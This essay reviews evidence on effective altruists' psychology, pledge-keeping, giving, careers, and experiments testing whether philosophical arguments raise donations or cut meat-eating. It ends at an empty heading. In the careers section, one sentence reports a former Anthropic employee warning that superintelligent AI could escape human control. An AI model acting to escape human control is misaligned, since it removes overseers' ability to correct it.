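How people found effective altruism made some difference to which causes they favoured. In the 2019 survey, respondents who came through The Life You Can Save, a charity Singer founded, had 2.3 times the odds of rating global poverty higher. Those who came through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of rating AI higher. If everyone simply followed the best argument, how they arrived should not matter for long. But the models behind these figures explained only 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in ratings, so how a member arrived is a poor guide to what she now thinks.

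### How members differ from the public

In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) ask why effective altruism is still a niche way of thinking when the idea seems obvious. Caviola and other psychologists had earlier looked for part of the answer in people's moral attitudes, and over ten studies they found two traits that predict interest in the movement. *Expansive altruism* is a willingness to spend one's own time or money on others, including distant strangers. *Effectiveness-focus* is a preference for whatever does the most good, even when that means passing over a person one would rather help. The scale for each trait has six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

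| Sample | Size | Mean expansive altruism | Mean effectiveness-focus | Scored 5 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, recruited online | 259 to 534, depending on the measure | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14% |
| New York University students | 96 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6% |
| Effective altruists | 226 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 81% |

The effective altruists scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the US adults on expansive altruism and about 1.6 above them on effectiveness-focus. Both gaps are large, but the groups differ more in how they think about helping than in how much they want to help. If scores follow a normal curve, roughly one US adult in seven scores at least as high on expansive altruism as the average member, and most of those people have never joined the movement.

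Joining may have caused some of the gap. The altruism scale includes statements that people living thousands of years from now deserve a lot of emphasis and that suffering matters roughly equally whatever the species, and members spend their time discussing arguments for these claims. Members were also younger than the US adults (29 on average, against about 42), and younger people scored a little higher on expansive altruism.

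Better evidence of selection comes from people who had not joined. The researchers gave 259 US adults a short summary of effective altruism and asked what they thought of it. Expansive altruism correlated at 0.47 with interest in learning more and at 0.49 with openness to changing career (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Effectiveness-focus correlated at 0.49 with overall agreement. So people who were already more altruistic tended to find the movement more attractive after reading only a summary. The figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers dropped statements that failed to predict interest when they built the scales.

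The two traits correlated at only 0.23. Many people would give a great deal to a cause they love but dislike comparing causes, and many others approve of comparing them but don't want to give much. The movement appeals most to people with both traits.

Members also know more about charity than most donors. In *Many obstacles to effective giving*, effective altruists held none of the misconceptions that the researchers had found among ordinary donors, and they overwhelmingly chose the most effective option. Such knowledge can change where a person gives without changing her values, as with the Oxford students who learned how much charities differ.

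*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. The three groups put about the same value on care and avoiding harm. But the effective altruists extended moral concern more widely than the public did, to outsiders, stigmatised groups, villains and animals, and expressed less concern for friends and family than either other group. Some of their apparently greater concern may therefore be concern spread more evenly. *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a separate study in which Giving What We Can pledgers also had wider moral concern and were more open-minded.

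Law and colleagues surveyed effective altruists and found that those with wider moral concern were more willing to favour distant people when that did more good, but did not report giving away a larger share of their income or time. If argument can widen people's moral concern, this is a reason to doubt that they will automatically give more as a result.

The effective altruists were also more willing to accept harming a few people to benefit many. They scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public on this measure and 1.18 above the organ donors, although the movement's founding texts reject such harm. A commitment that can override the rule against harming people goes further than one that only leads someone to give up a holiday. But agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, and Law and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have been signalling that they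 judge actions by their consequences.

### Feeling, reasoning and the weight on strangers

In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) analyse the same participants' results on tests of reasoning and empathy. The effective altruists enjoyed hard thinking more than the public did and were better at problems with a tempting wrong answer. They scored no higher than the public on empathic concern and were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. The organ donors scored higher than the public on most of the empathy measures.

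Of all the survey results, this one best fits the idea that reflection enlarges a mild concern. The participants had roughly ordinary sympathy and an unusually strong taste for reasoning, and they reported giving away 15.5 per cent of their income. But the researchers recruited partly through Giving What We Can's online channel, so many participants had probably already pledged 10 per cent. They may also have had a taste for reasoning before they joined the movement, and been drawn to it for that reason, since it prizes reasoning.

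Differences among effective altruists are also evidence against the idea that reflection increases commitment. Those who scored higher on reasoning reported giving a smaller share of their income and volunteering less. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may draw attention to other uses for the money. Higher scorers did tend to choose more effective charities, so reasoning may do more to direct generosity than to increase it.

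One of the tasks, social discounting, comes close to measuring the weight a person gives to a stranger. People choose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, who may be a close friend or almost unknown to them. Most people give up less as the other person becomes more distant. The effective altruists chose the larger sum for the other person more often than the public did, and the organ donors more often still. This suggests that members give strangers more weight than most people do, though the money was hypothetical and nobody measured their choices before they joined.

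Low social discounting also appears in people who have no particular connection with effective altruism. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, Rhoads and colleagues (2023) studied people who had carried out heroic rescues, donated a kidney, part of a liver, bone marrow or stem cells, or worked in humanitarian aid. Three features best distinguished them from other adults: less discounting of distant people's interests, less personal distress when others suffer, and more honesty and humility. Adults in two further samples did not correctly predict this result.

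People can evidently come to make large sacrifices for strangers without a theory of how to do the most good, but it seems hard to produce such people on purpose. According to Georgetown University, an online course in loving-kindness meditation, which is meant to cultivate goodwill towards others, did not make typical adults more generous. Meditation is very different from argument, but the result is consistent with the view that unusual altruists mostly start out unusual.

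### How many take up the ideas

Most people who like the idea of effective altruism don't act on it. In one survey, 259 US adults read a summary of effective altruism and rated their agreement with it at 4.8 out of 7 on average. While 45 per cent said they would consider giving away a tenth of their income, only 24 per cent were interested in signing up for a newsletter. Only about 10,000 people worldwide have taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give a tenth of their income.

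To turn this into a rate, one needs to know how many people have encountered the ideas, and asking them directly gives too high a number. When Caviola and his colleagues asked the 96 New York students whether they had heard of effective altruism, 8 per cent said yes and another 23 per cent said "kind of". The researchers then asked these students to explain it, and only one, who mentioned earning money to give it away, showed any sign of knowing what the movement was.

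One student in 96 is weak evidence for a national estimate, but if the same share, about 1 per cent, of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States understood the basic idea, that would be 2.6 million people. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts about 10,000 actively involved people worldwide. Even if all of them were American, less than 0.4 per cent of those who understood the idea would have taken it up. The rate would be about 4 per cent if only one adult in a thousand understood it, and less than 0.1 per cent if one in twenty did.

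These rates leave out people who give effectively on their own and never come to the Centre's attention. They also count everyone who can explain the movement, including many who haven't considered its arguments and will only have read one news story about a fraud trial or a quarrel over AI. The share must be higher among people who have thought the arguments through, but no survey has followed such a group from first contact. The share was about a sixth among people who explored the movement through the Centre's programmes in 2025, but they were already interested enough to look into it.

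Something besides attitudes also seems to keep people from getting involved. If 14 per cent of the 2.6 million Americans who understand the idea scored 5 or more on both of Caviola's scales, the same share as in the sample of US adults, about 360,000 of them would have attitudes like those of most members. At most 10,000 of those 360,000 are actively involved.

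## What records of giving, careers and drop-out show

By late November 2026 almost 11,500 people in 120 countries had taken the 10 per cent pledge, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). The pledge lasts until retirement, according to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*. Before 2014 it covered only donations to fight poverty in developing countries.

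The pledge sets giving at a tenth of income, so it suits a donor who wants to do her part better than one who gives until the next dollar would do more good if she kept it. The first donor can honor the pledge for 35 years without ever asking whether a tenth is enough. Doing so would show a serious but limited commitment.

### How many pledgers keep giving

Pledgers do not have to report their gifts. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 per cent record a gift in their first year. The share then drops quickly and levels off. The curve Whitfield fitted to about ten years of data gives these figures:

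| Years since pledging | Pledgers recording a gift of any size |
|---|---|
| 0 (first year) | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 29% |
| Long run | 28% |

A gift of $50 counts here as much as a tenth of a salary, although people who record gifts average about $8,500 a year.

Some people keep the pledge without reporting their donations. In the comments on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, someone who has been a pledger for ten years admits to having barely reported. To find out how common this is, Giving What We Can surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing for 2023. Only about one in ten replied, and of those 48 people, 28 had given. Staff then followed up with 50 of those who hadn't replied. Six gave a figure, which was zero in every case, and two more said they had given but named no amount.

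About 40 per cent of established pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023 if the majority who didn't respond resembled those six, and about 73 per cent did if they resembled the 48. Whitfield thinks the truth is much closer to the lower figure, although that estimate relies on a very small sample. I think that's probably right, because people who have kept a public promise have more reason to answer a survey about it than people who have broken one.

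Surveys of the wider movement give more favourable results. According to the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, 69 per cent of the pledgers in the sample gave enough over 2015 and 2016 to be on track to meet the pledge, against 17.6 per cent of other respondents. But the sample included only pledgers who were still attached enough to effective altruism to fill in its survey. Even in such a sample, an earlier analysis by Rethink Priorities found that the median pledger gave 7.22 per cent of income. Some of those who fell short may have been students or people who had only just signed.

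Whitfield estimates that the average pledger will give about $100,000 by retirement. That is about a third of the almost $300,000 that someone would give by donating $8,500 every year for 35 years. Giving What We Can also asked pledgers how much they would have given if it had not existed, and concluded that it had caused about 33 per cent of their donations. Among the largest donors the figure was 14 per cent. So it seems that most of the money would have been given without the organisation. The arguments may have persuaded some of these donors before they heard of the pledge, but these estimates do not measure that effect.

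### Lapsing and value drift

Effective altruists use the term "value drift" for a gradual change in what a person cares about, especially one that leads her to abandon altruistic plans. A pledger may also stop giving because she loses her job or returns to university. Most people who answered the follow-up survey said they had no income or meant to give later. Whitfield suspects that pledgers who had given up on the pledge altogether were less likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how many lapses involve a change of values.

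Pledgers drop out faster than Giving What We Can had previously estimated, according to its *2025 Impact evaluation*, but those who stay give more over time. Higher pay may explain part of that increase. People who tried a temporary pledge before taking the full one were much more likely to keep giving. The trial may have taught them what they could afford, or it may have deterred people who would have quit later.

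The levelling-off in Whitfield's curve has a simpler explanation than commitment growing stronger with practice. Suppose that, of every 100 new pledgers, 28 keep recording gifts indefinitely, 41 never record any, and 31 start but drop out over time, about half of those remaining each year. These proportions reproduce the table exactly without anyone becoming more committed. The 28 may already have differed from the others when they signed.

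Average gifts from people who pledged between 2009 and 2012 rose over the years. Whitfield left this group out of the forecast because later pledgers had not followed the same pattern. The group includes the founders of Giving What We Can and Dario Amodei, who signed in 2010 as a student. Journalists usually write about these early pledgers, who are a poor guide to the thousands who signed later.

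### What members give

The Effective Altruism Survey last asked about donations in 2020, when respondents reported what they had given in 2019. The median respondent gave 2.96 per cent of income according to Rethink Priorities, though another edition of the analysis, *Donations*, puts it at 2.14 per cent. About one in five gave at least 10 per cent. The figures were broadly similar among non-students who worked full-time and earned more than $10,000. Their median was 2.92 per cent, and 24 per cent of them gave at least a tenth.

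The average share was 9.4 per cent, much higher than the median, because a few people gave a great deal. About 1.3 per cent of donors, probably about twenty people, gave $6.4 million, or 60 per cent of the total. Rethink Priorities reported similar figures for the previous year, with a median of 3.23 per cent and 57 per cent of the money coming from the top 1.3 per cent of donors.

Americans give about 2 per cent of their disposable income to charity, but that figure is a national total divided by national income, and large donors account for much of it. In Indiana University's long-running household panel, only about half of American households gave anything in 2018, so the median household gave almost nothing. Comparing the median effective altruist with the 2 per cent figure therefore understates how much more she gives than her neighbours. On either comparison effective altruists give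 more than the public, perhaps several times more, but most of them give a small part of their income, as many other donors do.

Religious tithing is a more demanding comparison. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints asks its members for a tenth of their income, and in a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 79 per cent of American Mormons said they paid it. This figure is also self-reported, by people whose standing in their church depends partly on paying. Even so, a community with clear rules and weekly meetings seems to get a far larger share of its members to give a tenth than effective altruism does. Giving 10 per cent is therefore not particularly good evidence that someone has reasoned her way to impartiality.

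Donation figures can understate or overstate commitment. The median student in the survey gave $154 in 2016 and the median non-student $1,538, but a student's small gift is weak evidence of what she will give once she has a salary. Other members save now in order to give later. Some figures may instead overstate commitment. The *EA Survey 2017 Series* warns that people who give little may be less likely to report it, and Giving What We Can's records used to count a recurring donation until the pledger cancelled the entry, even if she had stopped paying. Someone who gives from a large fortune may also not notice the loss.

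### Careers

Someone may give up income instead of donating it. An engineer who leaves a $200,000 job for a charity that pays $80,000 gives up $120,000 a year before tax, but if she donates nothing, she counts as a non-donor in a donation survey. A colleague who stays in the old job and donates 10 per cent gives up $20,000. Rethink Priorities found in the 2018 survey that members in research roles earned less than their peers and gave substantially less. Some of them may already have given up income by taking the job.

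It is hard to say how many people have changed career. 80,000 Hours counts more than 3,000 people who have told it that its advice led them to change their career plans significantly, but some of them may never take the jobs they now plan to. A student who meant to become a consultant and now means to work on pandemic policy has not yet given anything up, and she may have been wavering already. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts about 2,700 people who are already in high-impact jobs, though not all of them changed career to get there.

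About 15 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey said they were earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. In the 2020 survey, the median person earning to give had donated 4.58 per cent of income, or $2,000. Only about 30 per cent had given a tenth of their income, and 13 per cent had given nothing.

Many were new to the movement. Among those who had joined between 2009 and 2014, the median donation was around 20 per cent of income and $20,000. Some newcomers may reach that level as their pay rises, but early joiners who lost interest were unlikely to answer the 2020 survey, so the median probably reflects mainly those who stayed committed. For now the label often describes what people intend to do. Its best-known advocate was Sam Bankman-Fried, pledger number 1,888, whose name Giving What We Can removed from its public list after his fraud conviction.

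Moves into AI safety are even harder to interpret. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked in the field full time, up from about 400 in 2022, but far from all of them are effective altruists. At Anthropic, at least 50 current and former employees have taken the 10 per cent pledge, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis cited by Infobae, and many early employees believed that developing AI safely was the most important work they could do.

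They may well have been sincere, but the work was also interesting and well paid, their colleagues were talented, and the company's shares have since made some of them very rich. A person whose commitment to humanity overrode everything else would have taken the job, and so would someone with ordinary ambition and a mild concern about AI. We could tell them apart only by seeing what they do when their aims conflict, for instance when the most useful post is a dull administrative one in an unfashionable city. Quitting a lucrative job on principle is stronger evidence of overriding commitment than accepting one. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control, is also a pledger, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). He is one case, and no one has published a count of such departures.

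### Money promised and money paid

Headline sums usually refer to pledges. In 2022 the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* reported that some 7,000 people had pledged $2.5 billion and paid a little over $250 million. Most of the rest was not yet due, since people give over their working lives. But the pledges averaged more than $350,000 per person, and Whitfield now expects people to give about $100,000 on average. If that is right, most of the pledged money will never be given. The donations that Giving What We Can has recorded since 2009 now total more than $500 million.

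The gifts promised from AI fortunes are much larger. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, which went public on 19 November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, including some stock options. At the closing price of $91.88 on 27 November, the seven holdings were worth about $156 billion. Eighty per cent of that is $125 billion, which is 250 times everything Giving What We Can has recorded.

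Takvim reports that none of the promised money has reached a charity yet. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator describes the promise as voluntary and revocable, with no timetable. The founders could also fulfil it by moving shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds, which may hold the money for years before passing it on. The company has also set aside about 5 per cent of its shares for a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of shares. About half the staff take part in the matching scheme. These gifts are better evidence than the founders' promise, because employees must give their shares before the company matches them.

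If the founders do pay, the gift will be one of the largest in history and could do enormous good. It would still be weak evidence of sacrifice, because each founder would keep shares worth about $4.5 billion and may feel the loss less than a teacher who gives away a tenth of her salary. They also wouldn't obviously lose control of the company, because a single special share, held jointly through a separate entity, gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

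### Fixed shares and reorganised lives

About 80 per cent of the people who answered the donation questions in 2020 had given less than 10 per cent of their income. Most of the rest probably gave close to 10 per cent. The analysis of pledge-keeping in the *EA Survey 2018 Series* found no large group giving around 20 per cent. Few donors seem to reach 10 per cent and then keep giving because the next gift would also save a life.

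Giving What We Can also offers a Further Pledge, under which a person decides how much she needs to live well and gives away everything above that. Twenty-two people have taken it, about one for every 500 who have taken the 10 per cent pledge. This count understates the number who live this way, because people on the 10 per cent pledge can give as much as they like.

More members have probably reorganised their working lives than their finances. The Centre counts 2,700 people in jobs it classes as high-impact, and it considers roughly 10,000 people actively involved. If all 2,700 were among the active members, they would make up just over a quarter of them. Fewer must have changed their career plans to take these jobs, and fewer still gave up something they badly wanted. A reasonable guess for that last group is a few hundred people, but nobody has counted them.

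## Experiments on whether argument makes people care more

Surveys of members and records of their giving can't separate persuasion from selection, because people decide for themselves whether to read Singer or join a movement. An experimenter can separate the two by randomly assigning what people read. If half of a large group reads an argument for giving and the other half reads about physics, the two halves will, on average, have cared equally about strangers beforehand. A large difference in what they give afterwards must then come from what they read.

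Researchers took up this question late. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, reviewed the direct evidence on university teaching. He found only four usable studies, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on gifts to student charities. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought four studies were too few to settle much. He has since worked on most of the experiments on the subject.

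### Arguments for giving money

Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) recruited 918 American online workers and divided them into four groups. One group read an argument in Singer's style that people have a duty to give away money they would otherwise spend on luxuries. Another read the true story of a family that a charity rescued from slavery. A third read both, and the control group read a passage from a school physics textbook. Participants were told that one in ten of them would receive a $10 bonus, and before learning who had won, each chose how much of the bonus to give to one of six charities.

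The physics readers gave $3.97 on average and the argument readers $4.17, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People who read the story gave $4.70, and those who read both texts gave $5.04. The argument readers were also no more inclined than the physics readers to agree that giving is good or that they felt motivated to give.

This is weaker evidence against argument than it looks. With a cautious margin of error, the 20-cent gap could be anything from a loss of about 55 cents to a gain of about 97 cents, so the argument may have had a fair-sized effect that the trial was too small to detect. The stories also had an advantage in the later experiments. In comments on *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022), Schwitzgebel recalls reading about 200 stories from charities' websites to pick the four his team used. They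 had no comparable stock of arguments to choose from.

So he and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, held a contest with a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, for an argument that would raise donations above those of a control group. Entries had to avoid using much story or emotion. They received about a hundred, half of them from philosophers, psychologists and experimental economists. In spring 2020, around 2,500 people each read one of 20 selected entries, and the five that drew the largest donations advanced to a second round with new readers. The new readers mattered because the best performers out of 20 will have had some luck in the first round.

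Schwitzgebel reports that the 471 people in the control group, who read the physics text, gave $2.58 on average, while readers of the five arguments, about 335 for each, gave averages of between $3.32 and $3.98. The average across the five arguments was $3.70, 44 per cent more than the control group gave. He detected no difference among the five arguments, and he concluded in Nautilus that such texts can lead people to give more, contrary to his earlier results.

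Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. In it they explain that $25 can prevent someone in a poor country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. They argue that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and that other people's children must matter more than a thousandth as much. The argument suits someone whose concern is mild, because a reader can value her own child hundreds of times more than a stranger's and still have reason to pay.

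Readers did not always notice that an argument had affected them. They were asked how persuasive the text was and whether it had changed their attitude or their donation. On a scale from –21 to +21, readers of the trachoma argument scored 8.4, compared with 4.7 for readers of the physics text. The other four arguments had all raised donations, but none scored reliably higher than the physics text.

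### Which arguments work

Kirstan Brodie, Jason Nemirow, Cushman and Schwitzgebel then tested all 90 usable entries on 8,982 people, each of whom read one. They conclude in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* that arguments did better when they mentioned children, named the specific effect of a donation or stressed that a small sum can do a lot of good. Answering objections, invoking experts or religion, and pointing out that all people are equivalent were less related to how much people gave.

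Schwitzgebel's tentative analysis, *What types of argument convince people* (2024), puts the average gift at $3.76 for arguments that mentioned children and $3.26 for the rest. Appealing to the reader's own interest, such as the pleasure of giving, seems to have made arguments less effective. Arguments that did so drew an average of $3.22, against $3.49 for the others. The best argument averaged $4.88, but only about 100 people read it, so the true figure could be 50 cents higher or lower.

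Nobody added or removed these features at random. An argument that mentions children usually differs from the others in more ways than that, and one very good entry can make all its features look effective. Even so, two of the features that worked best were facts about what money can achieve, which can increase giving without changing anyone's values.

One result does fit Singer's picture of concern spreading outwards. Schwitzgebel takes from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi the idea that moral growth starts with our reaction to someone near us and continues when we notice that distant people are similar in the ways that matter. A graduate student who read the 90 arguments found six that used this reasoning. These six drew $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for the others. But six is a small number, and at least one of them, which drew $4.88, also had most of the other successful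 features.

### A broader sample and larger stakes

A separate team that also included Singer and Lindauer offered more money to a broader sample. *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 975 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each had a chance of winning $100 and could promise part of it to a charity fighting poverty. Some read the pond argument and an evolutionary explanation of why nearby children move us more than distant ones. Others saw a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom a charity had helped. The control group went straight to the question about donating.

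The control group promised $35.66 on average, the argument group $41.83 and the photograph group $45.51. Using both appeals did not work reliably better than using one. The effect of the argument was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test for an increase, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval included zero.

The answers about feelings fit less well with the idea that argument makes people care more. After choosing a donation, participants rated their sympathy for children in severe poverty, how close they felt to them and how much moral responsibility they had to help. The groups did not differ reliably on any of these ratings. Average sympathy was 4.07 in the argument group and 4.09 in the control group. If the argument raised donations, it seems to have done so without raising the concern people reported.

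The table compares the three trials, showing average gifts as a share of the possible bonus. The last column is the gain from the argument divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual gifts varied.

| Trial | Control group | Argument | Story or photograph | Gain from argument, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and McVey | 40% | 42% | 47% | 0.06 |
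| Contest, second round | 26% | 37% | not tested | about 0.4 |
| Lindauer and colleagues | 36% | 42% | 46% | 0.2 |

Later work has mostly followed this pattern. Across four experiments, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, found that every group that read a story gave about $1 more than the control groups, but only some of the groups that read arguments did. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, ran three experiments on donations to a programme that gives cash to poor people. A Singer-style argument and a set of facts about the programme's results both led to larger donations than the control condition, but a recipient's own story led to the largest.

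Vieira and colleagues then showed one group figures describing a highly effective programme and another group figures describing a programme that had barely helped anyone. Both groups gave about the same amount. They behaved more like the second donor in the earlier arithmetic, who gives a fixed 2 per cent, than like the first. Seeing figures seems to have encouraged people to give, regardless of how effective the programme was.

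The stakes were also small. Only one participant in ten received the $10 in the contest, so an argument that raised the average promise by a dollar cost each reader about 10 cents on average. The money was a windfall too, and more than 80 per cent of Lindauer's control group gave some of theirs away without reading any appeal.

### When thinking lowers giving

In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known evidence that deliberation can make people less generous. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they ran four experiments in which they gave each participant five one-dollar bills, a letter asking for money, and an envelope for whatever the participant chose to donate. One letter described Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, and another gave statistics about the millions of Africans short of food.

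People gave Rokia $2.38 on average and the statistical victims $1.14. When the letter about Rokia also included the statistics, gifts fell to $1.43. In another experiment, participants who solved arithmetic problems before reading about her gave $1.26, while those who first answered questions about their feelings gave $2.34.

Small and her colleagues also told some people that donors respond more to one identified person than to statistics. Those people gave less to Rokia and hardly any more to the statistical victims, so they became more consistent by lowering the larger gift. Singer wants readers who notice such an inconsistency to strengthen their weaker concern instead.

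It is unclear how far to rely on this result. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the experiments with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023). Participants did not favour the identified victim to begin with, and deliberation made no detectable difference. But the donations were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to give away real money. Lindauer and colleagues, who used real money, found that adding an argument to a photograph did not reduce donations. Perhaps statistics discourage people from giving but reasons to help do not.

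For *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood worked with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity, to vary the letters it posted to past donors. Every letter told the story of someone the charity had helped, and some also described scientific evidence that its programme worked. Across the whole mailing, the evidence had no effect on how many people gave or how much. Among recent donors, however, the evidence made people whose past gifts were large more likely to give and led them to give more, while people whose past gifts were small gave less.

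Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors mostly want to help, so evidence that a gift will help encourages them. Small donors may give more for the pleasant feeling of giving, which reading a paragraph about research can spoil. This explanation is a guess about motives, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, since there was no overall effect. If they are right, the same reflection will strengthen some people's mild concern and weaken others', depending on whether they mainly wanted to help or to enjoy giving.

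### A class on eating meat

The strongest evidence that argument changes behaviour comes from a study of students' lunches. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Students in both groups read an article, could watch a related video and spent 50 minutes in a discussion group. The meat group read a defence of vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels.

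The researchers then looked at 13,642 dining-card purchases made on campus by 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 per cent before the class to 45 per cent afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Opinion changed as well, with 43 per cent of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* quotes the team's early finding that meat-eating did not go back up during the two months of monitoring.

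This is better evidence than the donation trials because students were choosing their ordinary lunches, day after day, usually with no researcher present. Meat purchases fell modestly, by about one in seven or eight. The drop could have come from many students skipping meat now and then or from a few giving it up.

The optional video, rather than the article and discussion, might have produced the earlier result. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested this with 730 students in three more classes. All of them read and discussed Rachels, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the footage made no detectable difference. In purchase records for 113 students, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases. Every student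 had studied the topic, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and a change in menus or season could explain part of the drop.

Another experiment found a similar effect that lasted much longer. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned students at an American college to hear a short talk on how meat affects the climate and health. The talk reduced students' meat purchases by about five percentage points, and in a 2023 paper the researchers reported no sign of a reversal after three years. But students could have cut back out of concern for their own health, so the result is weaker evidence that argument makes people care more about animals or strangers.

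Schwitzgebel and McVey mention that in the same programme of classroom research, arguments for vegetarianism influenced students' reported attitudes, while arguments for donating hardly did. Perhaps most students already approved of charity and had little money to give. A meatless lunch, by contrast, costs nothing extra, and many students may never have heard a serious case against eating animals.

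### Choosing behind a veil

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that the fair rules for a society are the ones people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member of the society they will be. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, turned this idea into an exercise and tested it in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people.

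In one case, a hospital can save nine earthquake victims by taking the oxygen supply from a patient who will die without it. Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people, and said what they would want the hospital to do. Anyone who wants to live has a reason to favour saving the nine, because they have a nine in ten chance of being one of them. Participants then judged the original case, in which they were not among the ten. More of them favoured saving the nine than in a control group that had skipped the exercise.

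The exercise also affected a real choice between two charities. About 62 per cent of the veil group chose the more effective one, compared with about 54 per cent of the control group. According to Huang and colleagues, the effect depends on impartial thinking, not just on taking someone else's perspective or working with probabilities.

Veil-of-ignorance reasoning can even lead people to judge against their own interest. In a later study of the COVID-19 crisis, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, whether hospitals short of ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants usually opposed the idea, but they supported it after imagining that they did not know whether they were young or old. The choice was hypothetical, since none of them was waiting for a ventilator.

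The choice between charities cost participants nothing, because the money was going to one or the other. Persuading people to give their own money is a different task. In Schwitzgebel's analysis of the contest entries, the eight arguments that used a veil of ignorance or a similar thought experiment raised no more money than the rest. Readers who meet the idea in passing may not work through it as carefully as Huang's participants did. Two perspective-taking exercises did increase gifts in the experiments by Vieira and colleagues. Still, impartial reasoning has so far been better at redirecting help than at increasing it, as Law and colleagues' survey of effective altruists also suggested.

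### Judging human extinction

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. According to Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, because they would think of the people killed. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second destroys humanity's future.

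Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested his prediction on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent in place of the 99. They counted a participant as finding extinction uniquely bad if she thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from none to 80. They also gave separate groups different versions of the question. These are the results for the British public:

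| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills humans | 23% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% |
| Catastrophe leaves humans unable to have children | 47% |
| Catastrophe kills humans, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Catastrophe kills humans, who would otherwise have had a utopian future | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people, but their judgement is easy to change. Reminding participants in a few sentences that humanity could rebuild unless everyone died doubled the share who agreed with him, even though the reminder included no argument that future people count. Many participants had presumably not thought about the future at all, rather than considering it and deciding that it mattered less.

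The utopian version further raised the share of participants who agreed with Parfit by stipulating that the lost future would have been very good. Some ordinary disagreement with longtermists may therefore be about how good the future will be, and only partly about whether future people matter. However, half the participants still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder, and those who agreed did not have to act on it. Schubert and his colleagues did not ask anyone to change career or pay for research on pandemics.

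When asked the question without the reminder, about 86 per cent of a small group of people who worked on reducing existential risks found extinction uniquely bad. The difference between this group and the public is much larger than the effect of the reminder. The rest of the difference may exist because arguments persuaded the group, or because people who already held this view were more likely to take up the work.

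### Do ethics professors behave better?

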